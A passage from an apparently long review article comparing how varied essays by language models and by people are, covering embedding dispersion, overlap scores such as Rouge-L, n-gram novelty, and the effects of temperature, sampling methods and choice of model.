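The original Llama was the exception, with essays about as varied as the human ones when measured by embeddings. These essays were also very poor. Raters gave 78% of them 2 or less out of 6, and their lengths varied more than any other model's. An essay that breaks off after a paragraph or wanders from the question is far from the others in embedding space, just as an essay with an original argument might be.

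Koala and Vicuna are both versions of the same Llama model with further training. Their average scores were 3.79 and 3.88, compared with 1.82 for the original Llama, and their essays were more alike than the original's. The extra training may have removed some real variety along with the failures. Testing this would require comparing only the competent essays, but just three of the original Llama's 200 essays scored 4 or higher.

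Zhong and colleagues took high similarity as a sign that models kept to the question. An examiner might well agree, since consistency is useful in a single answer, but similarity is a drawback if hundreds of people submit the essays. All ten models are now old, and a temperature of 0.4 would tend to make their essays more alike. The study is therefore better evidence about models of that period, and about what can falsely look like variety in embeddings, than about current models.

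### One question about the four-day week

*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from October 2026 that used a current model and again kept to a single question. The researchers asked people recruited through Prolific to write at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of two favourable and two critical sources. In one condition, 99 people wrote without a model. The researchers blocked copying between the writing page and other windows to discourage people from using outside chatbots.

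They also had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview write 100 essays at a temperature of 1.0. Each came from a separate call with the same instructions and summaries that people received. The order of the summaries varied in the same way for both groups.

The researchers measured the variety of a group of essays by its dispersion, which is the mean squared distance of the essays' embeddings from their average. If every embedding has a length of 1, the dispersion of 100 essays is 99% of their mean pairwise cosine distance, so the two measures are nearly interchangeable.

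| Essays | Number | Average words | Dispersion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People writing alone | 99 | 277 | 0.179 | 0.167–0.188 |
| People with a chatbot from the start | 98 | 308 | 0.188 | 0.178–0.194 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview alone | 100 | 496 | 0.065 | 0.061–0.068 |

The model's essays were 63.6% less dispersed than the essays people wrote alone. The intervals are too far apart for chance to plausibly explain the difference.

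It is less clear how much of the difference comes from arguments. The model's essays were nearly twice as long as the human ones and varied much less in length, with a standard deviation of 38 words compared with 103. The human essays came from 99 people from five countries, each with their own way of writing, while one model wrote all the others. The model had about 500 words to fill, so it may also have covered all four summaries every time, while people picked the ones they found useful. Finally, the embeddings came from another Google model, which could conceivably place text from the same model family closer together.

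Su, Rimell and colleagues did not match the essays' arguments, so the 63.6% combines all of these differences. They could separate some of the differences fairly easily by asking the model for 277-word essays, or by embedding a one-sentence summary of each essay's main argument instead of the whole essay. The experiment also covers only one model and one question.

The result for people who had a chatbot is more puzzling. On average, 47% of the words in their essays came verbatim from the chatbot, which used the same Gemini model, yet their essays were slightly more dispersed than those of people who wrote alone. Two other groups, who had to wait or begin their own draft before the chatbot would write text for them, had almost the same dispersion, at 0.187 and 0.188.

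Their essays may still have contained fewer arguments. A pool that mixes human and model text can be spread out just because the two kinds of text are far apart. The chatbot group was probably such a mixture. About 29% of its essays contained no run of eight words from the chatbot, so others must have been mostly chatbot text to bring the average to 47%.

The published figures allow a rough check, which the researchers do not make themselves. They report each group's average position along the direction in which all the essays differ most. People who wrote alone average −0.122, the model's essays average 0.291, and the essays written with a chatbot from the start average −0.014, about a quarter of the way from the first group to the second. Now imagine a pool with three human essays for every model essay, drawn from the two unmixed groups. Its dispersion would be about

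0.75 × 0.179 + 0.25 × 0.065 + 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.413² = 0.182

The first two terms are the spread within each kind of essay. The third comes from the gap between the two averages, which is 0.413 along this direction. Replacing a quarter of the human essays with a tight cluster of model essays would therefore slightly increase the dispersion, even though a quarter of the pool would now have much the same content. The calculation may understate this effect, because the groups may also differ along other directions. Counting arguments would be a much better test of whether the chatbot narrowed what people wrote.

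### A pool in which every essay answers a different question

Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) found almost no gap in variety between 826 human essays and 826 essays by GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3. The comparison demonstrates a software package, described in *emb-diversity*, that calculates 22 measures of variety from embeddings. One embedding model represented the essays' meaning, and another, trained to be independent of content, represented their style.

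| Measure | Human essays | Model essays |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, mean pairwise distance | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Meaning, Vendi score | 89.0 | 83.8 |
| Style, mean pairwise distance | 0.348 | 0.089 |
| Style, Vendi score | 3.3 | 1.57 |

According to the appendix, the researchers took one human essay and one model essay for each of 826 questions, then put the human essays in one pool and the model essays in another. No two essays in a pool answer the same question, so a distance of 0.825 mostly measures how far apart the questions are. It can't show that the models varied their content as much as people did and were uniform only in style.

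The essays came from a collection described in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (Gehring and Paaßen, 2025). It combines coursework from 35 university disciplines with essays by American school pupils and learners of English. A chemistry report will be far from an essay about school uniforms in embedding space, whoever writes them. A model that gave the same answer to every question about uniforms could still score 0.824, because the pool contains only one of those answers.

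Gehring and Paaßen noticed that kind of repetition. They needed five model essays on each question for the school tasks, and repeating a question gave them highly similar essays. They solved this by having a model paraphrase each question four times. They don't report a measurement of how similar the original essays were, but their observation concerns the kind of variety that the later comparison could not measure.

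Pooling essays on different questions hides most of a gap in variety, even when each question has many essays. Suppose a pool contains 800 essays, with 20 on each of 40 questions. Only 7,600 of the 319,600 pairs of essays (2.4%) share a question. If the average distance between essays on the same question is 0.4 for people and 0.2 for models, halving the distance in those pairs lowers the overall mean by only 0.024 × 0.2, or about 0.005.

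The table shows the same invented gap under four designs, assuming that essays on different questions are 0.85 apart on average.

| Design of an 800-essay pool | Pairs that share a question | Human mean distance | Model mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question, 800 essays | 100% | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 2 questions, 400 essays each | 49.9% | 0.625 | 0.525 |
| 40 questions, 20 essays each | 2.4% | 0.839 | 0.835 |
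| 800 questions, 1 essay each | 0% | 0.850 | 0.850 |

Calculating distances separately for each question and then averaging across questions solves the pooling problem. The GRE study and the four-day week experiment could detect a gap because both compared essays on the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues had a milder version of the problem, since a sample of 100 arguments about economics would include many different debates.

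Pooling matters less for the style results, because the second embedding model was designed to ignore content. The difference between 0.348 and 0.089 is large and probably real. But hundreds of people wrote the human essays, from pupils of about twelve to final-year university students, while only two models wrote the others, so a wide gap in style is to be expected. That gap does not measure how many different arguments the two models would make about school uniforms.

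### How similar two different ideas are

It is not obvious what counts as high similarity, even when all the texts answer the same question. Jiang and colleagues calculated the average similarity of the 50 responses that each model gave to each request, and it was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The researchers interpreted these figures as evidence that models repeat themselves and each other. For comparison, they reported a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2 for randomly paired responses.

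Schaeffer and colleagues objected to using random pairs as the reference point. A random pair might combine a blurb for an invented religion with an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be closer together than that pair, because they share a topic and usually a format. A fairer comparison would use two answers to the same request that express different ideas.

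They looked for such pairs among responses from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. For 50 requests, they grouped the responses by their embeddings and paired responses from different groups. This is somewhat circular, because the same embeddings determine both the groups and the similarities. So for 15 of the requests, they also had Claude Fable 5 read 100 responses and label the main idea in each, without using embeddings. The results were similar.

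| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.11 | not reported | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | not reported | 81% | 61.2% |

Two responses with different ideas often score above 0.7, and between a fifth and a third of such pairs score above 0.8. Two responses that score 0.8 may share an idea, or one may compare time to a river while the other compares it to a thief. Jiang and colleagues accept part of this criticism in the current version of their article, which describes the random pairs as "not a matched baseline" for responses to the same request.

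The criticism doesn't remove the whole effect. Pairs in the last row score above 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as pairs with different ideas under the first method, and 3.1 times as often under the second. If the rows are comparable, the minimum share of all pairs that would have to share an idea to bring the total to 61.2% is between 43% and 52%. This minimum assumes that every pair sharing an idea scored above 0.8, and the share would have to be higher if some scored below.

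The rows may not be fully comparable, however. The 61.2% comes from a test of min-p sampling, a method meant to make responses more varied. Jiang and colleagues describe the figure in their text as a share of response pairs, and Schaeffer and colleagues treat it that way. But the caption of the corresponding chart describes average similarities, as in the main test, so the figure could instead be the share of sets whose average exceeds 0.8. If so, dividing it by a share of individual pairs would not give a meaningful ratio.

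The best-known example in the dispute shows why reading the responses is worthwhile. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and plotted them. They saw two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found that such a plot keeps only 25–41% of the variation in the embeddings, depending on the subject of the metaphor and the embedding model. They then used a language model to identify the comparison in each response. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses and the weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket.

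The river appeared in 90.2% of the older responses from the 43 models, and weaving in only 3.3%. The plot was therefore misleading about the second group, but the labels hardly make the models look more original, because one idea dominates even more than two groups would suggest and the many others are rare. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human responses might be lopsided as well.

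Neither team can settle that question, because neither has human responses to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three requests, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models. Their reference point also relies entirely on model responses. If models share a way of writing that makes different ideas look alike, that style raised the scores of 0.70 and 0.72, and responses from two people with different ideas might score lower.

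Both articles also deal mostly with short texts, so their thresholds may not apply to essays. In the experiment on the four-day week, the reported dispersion implies an average similarity of about 0.82 among the essays that people wrote alone, if its embeddings have a length of 1. Under the 0.8 threshold, those 99 people would count as having converged, even though they wrote independently. The experiment used a different embedding model with its own scale, so the threshold cannot be carried over to it. Similarities within the experiment can still be compared, and the language model's essays average about 0.93, which makes them more alike than the human essays.

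## Shared wording and n-gram novelty

Software can count shared words and phrases without judging arguments or turning essays into embeddings. The counts are exact and easy to repeat, but researchers use "diversity" and "originality" for several different measures. Overlap is the amount of wording shared by essays in a pool. Novelty is the share of an essay's n-grams that do not occur in a reference corpus, a large outside collection of text. Lexical diversity usually means the variety of words within a single essay.

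### Overlap in three short sentences

These invented sentences about library fines have nine words each:

- A: Libraries should abolish fines because they hurt poor readers.
- B: Scrap overdue charges, because these penalties harm low-income borrowers.
- C: Libraries should keep fines because they help poor readers.

A and B make the same argument in different words. A and C take opposite sides for opposite reasons. A defender of C might say that fines make borrowers return books that poor readers cannot afford to buy.

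Rouge-L, a common overlap score, uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. One version doubles the length of this sequence and divides the result by the total number of words in both texts, so identical texts score 1. A and B share only "because", which gives 2 ÷ 18, or 0.11. A and C share seven words in order, which gives 14 ÷ 18, or 0.78.

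| Pair | Same argument? | Rouge-L | Three-word cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | 0.11 | 0 |
| A and C | No | 0.78 | 0.14 |

The last column uses the kind of score that Zhong and colleagues calculated for the GRE essays, based on runs of exactly three words. Each sentence contains seven such runs, and A and C share only "fines because they", so their similarity is 1 ÷ 7. Changing two words is enough to break up most of the runs. The opposed pair still gets a higher similarity than the agreeing pair on both scores.

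Self-BLEU extends the idea to a whole pool. It calculates how many of each essay's n-grams also occur in the other essays, then averages the results. A higher score means more repetition. As with the unique rate, pools must be the same size for a fair comparison.

The contrast is usually weaker in full essays. Any two long texts on one question share many ordinary words in the same order, and people who make the same argument often use some of the same vocabulary.

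### Novelty against outside text

To measure novelty, a researcher looks up each n-gram from an essay in a reference corpus, such as a large collection of web pages or a model's training data, and calculates the share that is missing. The result depends heavily on n, because almost all of an essay's individual words will be in the corpus but most of its ten-word sequences will not, whether a person or a model wrote it.

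Novelty and overlap can suggest opposite conclusions about how varied a pool of essays is. If ten essays all call fines "a toll booth in front of the bookshelf", a phrase nobody has used before, the wording is new to the corpus but repeated throughout the pool. If ten other essays each open with a different old proverb, their openings are neither novel nor shared.

Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Padmakumar and He measured novelty in this sense, because both compared essays only with others in their own collections. A novelty score would help detect copying, because a long run of words that also appears elsewhere probably came from there. It would be much less useful for finding new arguments, since an essay can make the familiar case against library fines in sentences nobody has written before, or an unusual case in stock phrases.

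For arguments, the equivalent of a reference corpus would be a large collection of the arguments people have made on the question. Kim and colleagues did something like this on a small scale by checking model arguments against those of the human writers in each debate.

### Essays written with GPT-3 and InstructGPT

Padmakumar and He used wording to measure ideas in one of the first experiments on this subject, which they ran between March and July 2023. Their 38 writers worked under three conditions: alone, with help from GPT-3, or with help from InstructGPT. GPT-3 is an OpenAI model that continues text, and InstructGPT is a version that OpenAI trained further on human feedback. The writers produced 100 essays of around 300 words in each condition, ten per topic.

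Each session consisted of three essays on different topics, one in each condition, with the order and topics assigned at random. When writers pressed the tab key, the software offered five possible continuations of their text, which they could accept, edit or reject. They had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but did not have to use any. The researchers set both models to produce fairly random text so that low randomness would not make the suggestions alike.

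On average, writers asked for suggestions about nine times per essay and accepted roughly 70% of the time with either model. GPT-3 contributed 36% of the characters in the essays written with it, and InstructGPT contributed 32%. Because people wrote most of the text and chose which suggestions to keep, these essays are not direct evidence about essays that a model writes alone.

To compare ideas, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo summarize each essay as a list of key points, about seven per essay. They joined each essay's points into one text and calculated its Rouge-L score against the text for every other essay on the same topic in the same condition. The average score was 0.1536 for people writing alone, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT.

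The difference between writing alone and writing with InstructGPT is 0.0124, an increase of about 8%. For two 80-word lists of key points, the longest shared sequence would grow from about 12 words to about 13. A reader would probably not notice this in any one pair of essays.

Padmakumar and He found the difference for InstructGPT statistically significant (p < 0.05), but not the smaller one for GPT-3. Their test treats the essays' scores as independent, although each pair of essays contributes to two scores and the same writers appear in all three conditions. The results by topic give a rough check, with the InstructGPT essays having the highest median similarity on seven of the ten topics. If the three conditions were equal, InstructGPT would rank highest on seven or more topics only about 2% of the time. The effect is probably real, but small on this measure.

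The researchers also calculated the share of distinct items in each pool by dividing the number of different n-grams or key points by the total. This measure differs from the unique rate that Kim and colleagues use. If five key points each appear twice, the distinct share is 50%, while the unique rate for the whole pool is 0.

| Distinct share of | Writing alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
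| Single words | 11.9% | 11.6% | 11.5% |
| Three-word runs | 89.8% | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| Five-word runs | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Key points, strict grouping | 98.2% | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| Key points, loose grouping | 54.3% | 51.4% | 49.4% |

In the InstructGPT essays, 2.3% of five-word runs were repeats, compared with 0.9% in the essays people wrote alone. Repeats were rare in both sets, but about two and a half times as common in the InstructGPT essays.

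Many of the repeated runs came from the essay questions. One question was whether it is wrong to focus on animal welfare when humans are suffering, and three of the ten most frequent five-word runs in the InstructGPT essays are overlapping pieces of that phrase, such as "to focus on animal welfare", which appeared 11 times. Another frequent run, "selfish to pursue risky sports", fits equally well into an essay on either side. The most frequent runs in the essays people wrote alone were more often all-purpose phrases such as "but on the other hand". The repeated phrases therefore show that InstructGPT kept closer to the wording of the question, not that its users made the same arguments.

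The key points seem closer to arguments, but the researchers grouped them by Rouge-L too. Two points could join a group only if their distance, 1 minus the Rouge-L score, was within a set limit, which ranged from 0.5 (strict) to 0.8 (loose). If sentences A, B and C were key points, then under every limit A and B would count as different ideas, because they are 0.89 apart, while A and C could count as one idea, because they are 0.22 apart.

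Real summaries are less awkward than these sentences because one model wrote all the key points and probably used similar words for similar ideas. The researchers also found the same trend with BertScore, which compares words by their embeddings, so the result is less likely to come only from exact wording. Having people judge which key points make the same claim would still be better.

The software recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could separate the writers' text from the model's. Common five-word sequences were about equally frequent in the writers' own text in all three conditions. The key points that writers contributed were also about equally similar whichever model they used, but the points from InstructGPT were more alike than those from GPT-3. Most of the extra similarity therefore came from the model's text, and there was little sign that people changed how they wrote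 the rest. Writers who accept more of the model's text would presumably make the pool of essays more similar.

### Varied words within one essay

Kendro and colleagues found that ChatGPT used more varied words than people did. They measured variety within each essay, so their finding does not conflict with the results above. The simplest measure of this variety is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number. It falls as a text gets longer, because writers keep reusing words such as "the" and "of". *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (2023) therefore uses a measure called MTLD, which is less sensitive to length.

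Kendro and colleagues controlled for essay length by counting the different words in every stretch of 50 consecutive words and averaging the counts. Human essays averaged about 38 or 39 different words per stretch, whatever the writer's level of education and whether or not English was their first language. ChatGPT's averages ranged from 41 for GPT-3.5 to 45 for o4-mini. A classifier (a program that learns to sort texts into groups) using four measures that do not depend on length correctly identified 70 of 72 test essays as human or ChatGPT.

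The same results are weak evidence that the model essays were more uniform than the human essays. Within each group of 30 human essays, the standard deviation of the 50-word score was between 1.6 and 2.1, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for each ChatGPT model. The model essays used more varied words, but the degree of variety was nearly the same in every essay by a given model. Some of this consistency is expected because the model essays were longer, so each score averages over more stretches of text.

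Rewriting by language models can have a similar effect on human essays. Using more than 880,000 texts, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that it reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, depending on the dataset and model, but preserved the core content. If the core content does survive, a set of essays could lose much of its variety in style without losing any arguments.

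Abdulhai and colleagues found more reason for concern that rewriting changes content. When models revised student essays on self-driving cars, the essays' embeddings shifted far in a common direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. Human revisions caused smaller shifts in more varied directions. Part of the models' shift may be the loss of stylistic variety that Sourati and colleagues measured, but a change of style cannot explain the revision that reversed one student's claim. Neither result shows how many distinct arguments the essays contained before and after rewriting.

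### College applications before and after ChatGPT

*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening in the AI Era*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compared personal statements sent to American universities before and after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and found that the words had become more varied while the ideas had become more similar. This latest version of the work covers 372,793 applicants to four universities, up from 83,160 applicants in the first version, *Impersonal Statements*, which covered fewer universities.

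The study measured variety in the words used, in the ideas of different sentences within an essay, and in the themes of whole essays. After ChatGPT's release, the variety of words increased, but sentences within an essay became more alike in meaning, and so did whole essays. Only the comparison of whole essays measures how much essays differ from one another. Similar sentences within an essay may just mean that it is well focused.

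A comparison over time cannot show which applicants used ChatGPT, and it also picks up other changes. An earlier version, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, reports checks that ruled out existing trends and the pandemic as explanations. The Supreme Court's June 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions may also have changed what applicants chose to write about.

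Controlled experiments are better evidence that AI caused the pattern, and Moon and colleagues ran three. According to an opinion piece in the Greek newspaper To Vima, students submitted admissions essays from before 2022 and used AI either to revise them or to produce new ones. Both methods increased the variety of words and reduced the variety of ideas, but the revised essays stayed more distinct from one another than the new ones. This fits Padmakumar and He's finding that the similarity came mainly from text the model supplied.

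The change was strongest among applicants from minority groups. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) cites earlier evidence that, even before chatbots, applicants from richer families used more varied vocabulary, partly because they had better access to writing support. ChatGPT may have given other applicants some of that polish while making the themes of their essays more alike.

These personal essays are limited evidence about arguments, because applicants usually write about their own lives rather than defend an answer to a disputed question. Two essays about moving to a new country may count as similar even if one writer learned to value independence and the other learned to rely on neighbours. But people with very different lives could make the same case against library fines.

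Raters judged essays written after ChatGPT's release to be more creative than earlier ones, which Moon and colleagues attribute to their more varied words. Raters still preferred the later essays when they considered many together. Readers may therefore not notice that ideas repeat, even after reading a whole pool of essays, unless they deliberately look for repetition.

The researchers also found that varied words tended to go with varied ideas in human writing, but that this link was weaker or reversed in model writing. Word variety might therefore be a rough guide to the variety of ideas among human writers, but it would tend to overstate the variety of models' ideas relative to people's. Overlap scores may have a similar bias. One could check by calculating Rouge-L for the pairs of essays that Kim and colleagues labelled, separately for human and model writers. If model essays with matching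 arguments share less wording than human essays with matching arguments, the same overlap score would correspond to more repeated arguments among model essays than among human ones.

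## Whether temperature or choice of model changes the result

Kim and colleagues generated every essay at a temperature of 1.0 and used only five models, so a higher temperature or a different model might produce more varied essays. A higher temperature can in theory bring out arguments that a model rarely makes, but researchers who changed the sampling settings still found model writing less varied than human writing. Switching models adds new details but few new reasons, at least on questions where the models already agree.

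### Temperature and a single choice

Before each draw, a language model gives every token a score. The software turns these scores into probabilities, so that a token with score z has the probability

exp(z ÷ T) ÷ (the sum of exp(z ÷ T) over all tokens)

where T is the temperature. Any temperature other than 1.0 has the same effect as raising each of the model's own probabilities to the power 1 ÷ T and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

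Suppose, unrealistically, that a model chooses its main argument about library fines in a single draw, and that three arguments have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. Temperature changes these odds by raising each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.4, the power is 2.5, and the three numbers become 0.768, 0.0009 and 0.0003. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the leading argument 99.8% of the probability. At a temperature of 1.5, the power is two-thirds, and the leading argument's share drops to about 78%.

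| Temperature | Share of the leading argument | Effective number of arguments | Chance that ten essays all make the leading argument | Average number of essays needed to see all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99.8% | 1.01 | 98% | about 2,600 |
| 1.0 | 90.0% | 1.48 | 35% | 32 |
| 1.5 | 77.5% | 1.99 | 8% | 14 |
| 2.0 | 68.1% | 2.33 | 2% | 10 |

In this simple case, temperature matters a great deal. At 0.4, the setting Zhong and colleagues used for nearly all of their GRE essays, there would be an 86% chance that 100 essays all made the same main argument, compared with almost no chance at 1.0.

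But temperature never changes how the three arguments rank in likelihood, so the leading one stays the most common at every setting. It also cannot add a fourth argument that the model has no chance of producing. The 3.4% unique rate probably reflects only each model's most common argument. If models really chose their arguments in one draw, that rate would be the same at any temperature, even if the full set of essays became much more varied.

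### Several hundred draws

A model samples several hundred tokens to write a real essay, and temperature affects the arguments only through those tokens. Many different openings can lead to the same argument, so the effect shown in the table can almost disappear.

Suppose that a model can open its essay in 22 ways. Twenty of the openings lead to the leading argument, and each has a probability of 4.5%. One opening leads to the second argument and has a probability of 6%, and one leads to the third and has 4%. The leading argument's share is then 90% at a temperature of 1.0, 90.4% at 1.5 and 87.7% at 0.4. Raising the temperature makes the openings' probabilities more equal, but 20 of the 22 lead to the same argument, so the essays would start in more varied ways and still mostly argue the same thing. At temperatures near zero, the software would nearly always pick the most probable opening,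 which leads to the second argument.

Real models probably fall somewhere between these two examples. Many current models also generate a passage of reasoning before they write the essay, so the main argument may be largely settled by the time the essay begins. Kim and colleagues had reasoning switched on for all five models.

High temperatures also carry a risk that grows with the length of the text, so a setting that works for a two-line metaphor can ruin an essay. Suppose one token in 10,000 is bad enough to derail an essay at a moderate temperature, and one in 100 at a high temperature. A 450-token essay then has about a 96% chance of avoiding every bad token at the moderate temperature and about a 1% chance at the high one.

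Two common methods reduce the risk of nonsense by removing improbable tokens before each draw, but they can also remove an essay's rarer arguments. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen level. In the example with three arguments, a top-p of 0.95 keeps the first two and removes the third. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most probable token's. In the same example, a min-p of 0.1 sets the cutoff at 0.09 and removes both rarer arguments. If the software applies a temperature of 2.0 first, the cutoff falls to about 0.07 and all three arguments remain.

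### Tests of sampling settings

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) compared ten Goodreads reviews of each of 742 books with reviews by five models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. They tried temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 and top-p values from 0.90 to 1.00. They also compared a plain request with one that asked the model to write as one of ten named people.

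Wu and colleagues concluded that changing the sampling and prompting was not enough to make up for the lost variety. For most books, for example, the average sentiment from the chat version of Llama 2 was above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 being the most positive, while the human averages covered the whole scale.

They also tested a temperature that started at 10 for the first token and fell steadily to 1.2 by the fiftieth. At a temperature of 10, a token that was a million times as probable as another becomes only about four times as probable. The opening is therefore close to random, and the model has to continue from it. This makes sense for essays because writers often state their main argument early. It is also a severe test, because a model that still produces its usual view after a nearly random opening is unlikely to produce a different one at a temperature of 1.2.

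These results are only indirect evidence about arguments, because uniformly favourable reviews can still praise different things about a book. Wu and colleagues also discarded generated reviews whose wording was too improbable, to remove incoherent text. At high temperatures, this filter may also have removed some unusual but sensible reviews. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

College admissions essays are closer in length and form to opinion essays. Moon, Green and Kushlev, in *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, analysed 2,200 of them in three preregistered studies. People wrote some and GPT-4 wrote the others, so the authorship of each essay was known, unlike in *Impersonal Statements*. The researchers measured how much each additional essay added to the pool of ideas. Human essays added more than GPT-4 essays did, and the gap widened as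 the pool grew. The gap persisted when the researchers changed the prompts and the model's parameters.

A widening gap would be expected if a model has a short list of ideas. In the example with three arguments, a higher temperature makes the third argument appear sooner, but later essays can't add a new one. The gap persisted after the changes, but they may still have shrunk it considerably. Also, the ideas in an admissions essay are mostly about the applicant's life, which a model has to invent.

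Jiang and colleagues tested min-p sampling on their short open-ended requests, using a min-p of 0.1, a temperature of 2.0 and no top-p limit. Their usual settings were a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. For similarity above 0.8, they report 61.2% with the new settings and 79% with the usual ones. If these figures are comparable, the new settings reduced repetition by about 18 percentage points, a real improvement, though most of the repetition remained.

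That improvement could have come from the higher temperature, since Jiang and colleagues changed three settings at once. Their usual settings, which they call "maximally aggressive sampling", were also less random than that name suggests. The top-p of 0.9 excluded the least probable tokens, so removing that limit would have made the responses more random at the same temperature.

In an earlier version of their article, Jiang and colleagues concluded from this test that models need to change in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p may not increase variety at all, in which case its failure is little evidence about other methods. They add that Jiang and colleagues offered no evidence that a change in training would work better. This criticism is sound, and Jiang and colleagues make a weaker claim in the current version. They call sampling methods an important part of the solution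 and also recommend better training, so that users do not have to find the right settings themselves.

Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with changes to the prompt, which increased variety as measured by embeddings but did not significantly increase the number of ideas. This is weak evidence that prompting fixes the lack of variety.

They also argue that models can produce other ideas, because those ideas already appear in ordinary responses. The river dominated their 750 metaphors for time, but the effective number of comparisons was 6.23. Much of that variety came from 132 responses, mostly from 5 of the 15 models, that listed metaphors instead of choosing one. Among the 617 responses that chose a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. An essay normally has to commit to one main argument, so the lower number is probably the better guide to how much essays would vary across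 repeated requests.

None of these tests matched the main arguments of opinion essays at several temperatures. This would be fairly simple to do with the debates that Kim and colleagues collected. A researcher could request ten essays from each model at temperatures of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.5, discard the incoherent ones, and match the main arguments of all the rest, not just one representative per model.

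### What another model adds

Someone who wants new arguments could also ask a different company's model. In the 16 newspaper debates in which all five models shared a main argument, Kim and colleagues calculated how many of each model's supporting reasons had no match in the other four models' essays, and how many of the human writers' reasons each model gave.

| Model, default prompting | Reasons no other model gave, counting substantial overlap as a match | Reasons no other model gave, counting only equivalent reasons | Human reasons matched, counting substantial overlap |
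|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.6% | 38.1% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.8% | 44.8% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 50.2% | 43.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.0% | 50.6% | 40.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 9.1% | 63.7% | 39.6% |

Under the looser definition, the differences between models are too small to rank them. The five models gave 350 reasons, or about 70 each, so Gemini's 1.6% is about one reason and MiniMax's 9.1% is about six. Chance could easily produce that difference. The difference is clearer under the stricter definition, with roughly 27 reasons for Gemini and 45 for MiniMax, so MiniMax probably does add more new detail.

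A model that adds more new detail does not come closer to what people argue. MiniMax produced the most reasons that no other model gave, but it matched slightly fewer of the human reasons than GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek did.

These figures measure what a fifth model adds to four others. A person who uses one model and then tries a second would find more new reasons, because only the first model's essays could already contain them. Switching may also be more useful in general than these results suggest, because Kim and colleagues chose debates in which all five models agreed. On the few questions where the models disagree, switching could change the main argument.

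A model's rank can also depend on the prompt. Gemini had the fewest reasons of its own under default prompting, but it produced by far the most varied sets when Kim and colleagues asked for variety. Someone who plans to ask for a set of different essays might therefore pick the wrong model by judging the variety of default essays.

### Newer models, smaller models and web search

All five of these models are recent, so comparing them cannot show whether variety is rising or falling. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They chose 155 topics, from democracy and nuclear weapons to historical events in 12 countries, and put each topic into the same 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay about it, producing 1.7 million responses.

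Another language model split the responses into 70 million separate claims. The researchers then grouped claims that implied each other and calculated the effective number of claims for each model on each topic. A sample can miss many of a varied model's rare claims, making the model look less varied than it is, so the researchers reduced the samples until each covered a similar share of what its model was likely to say.

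Newer models generally produced more varied claims than older ones, except in Alibaba's Qwen family. Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 showed the largest gains over their predecessors. At least for claims, this contradicts the idea that models are steadily becoming more uniform.

Larger models produced less varied claims. Medium-sized models averaged an effective number of about 910 claims per topic, while small models had about 219 more and large models about 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more of their training text and so return to the same material, but they did not test this explanation.

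*Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* reports that larger models are more creative in word-association and writing tasks, but that the gains shrink with each increase in size. The result held after adjustment for temperature. However, a large model could make more surprising associations in each response and still make the same ones every time. Variety between responses matters more for a pool of essays.

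Giving a model passages from the web raised the effective number of claims from about 940 to about 1,596, a larger effect than changing the model's size. The gain was greater for countries whose search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73), so the benefit seems to depend on what the search finds. Claims taken directly from up to 40 web pages had an effective number of about 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Kim and colleagues did not allow web search, so their results may understate the variety of essays from products that search before writing.

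However, essays can make varied claims without making varied arguments. Five essays could each support the same case against library fines with a different set of 40 facts, which would give 200 claims but only one main argument. Newer models may simply include more facts in each answer, which would raise the number of claims without changing what the essays argue. The 200 prompts also differ from one another, so part of the variety comes from the prompts themselves.

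Kim and colleagues tested models newer than any of these 27, and those models still agreed on their main arguments in most debates. If the trend in claims has continued, it has not removed that agreement. The two results can both be true if recent models support similar arguments with more varied details. The results under the stricter and looser definitions of a matching reason also suggest this.

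### Preference training as a possible cause

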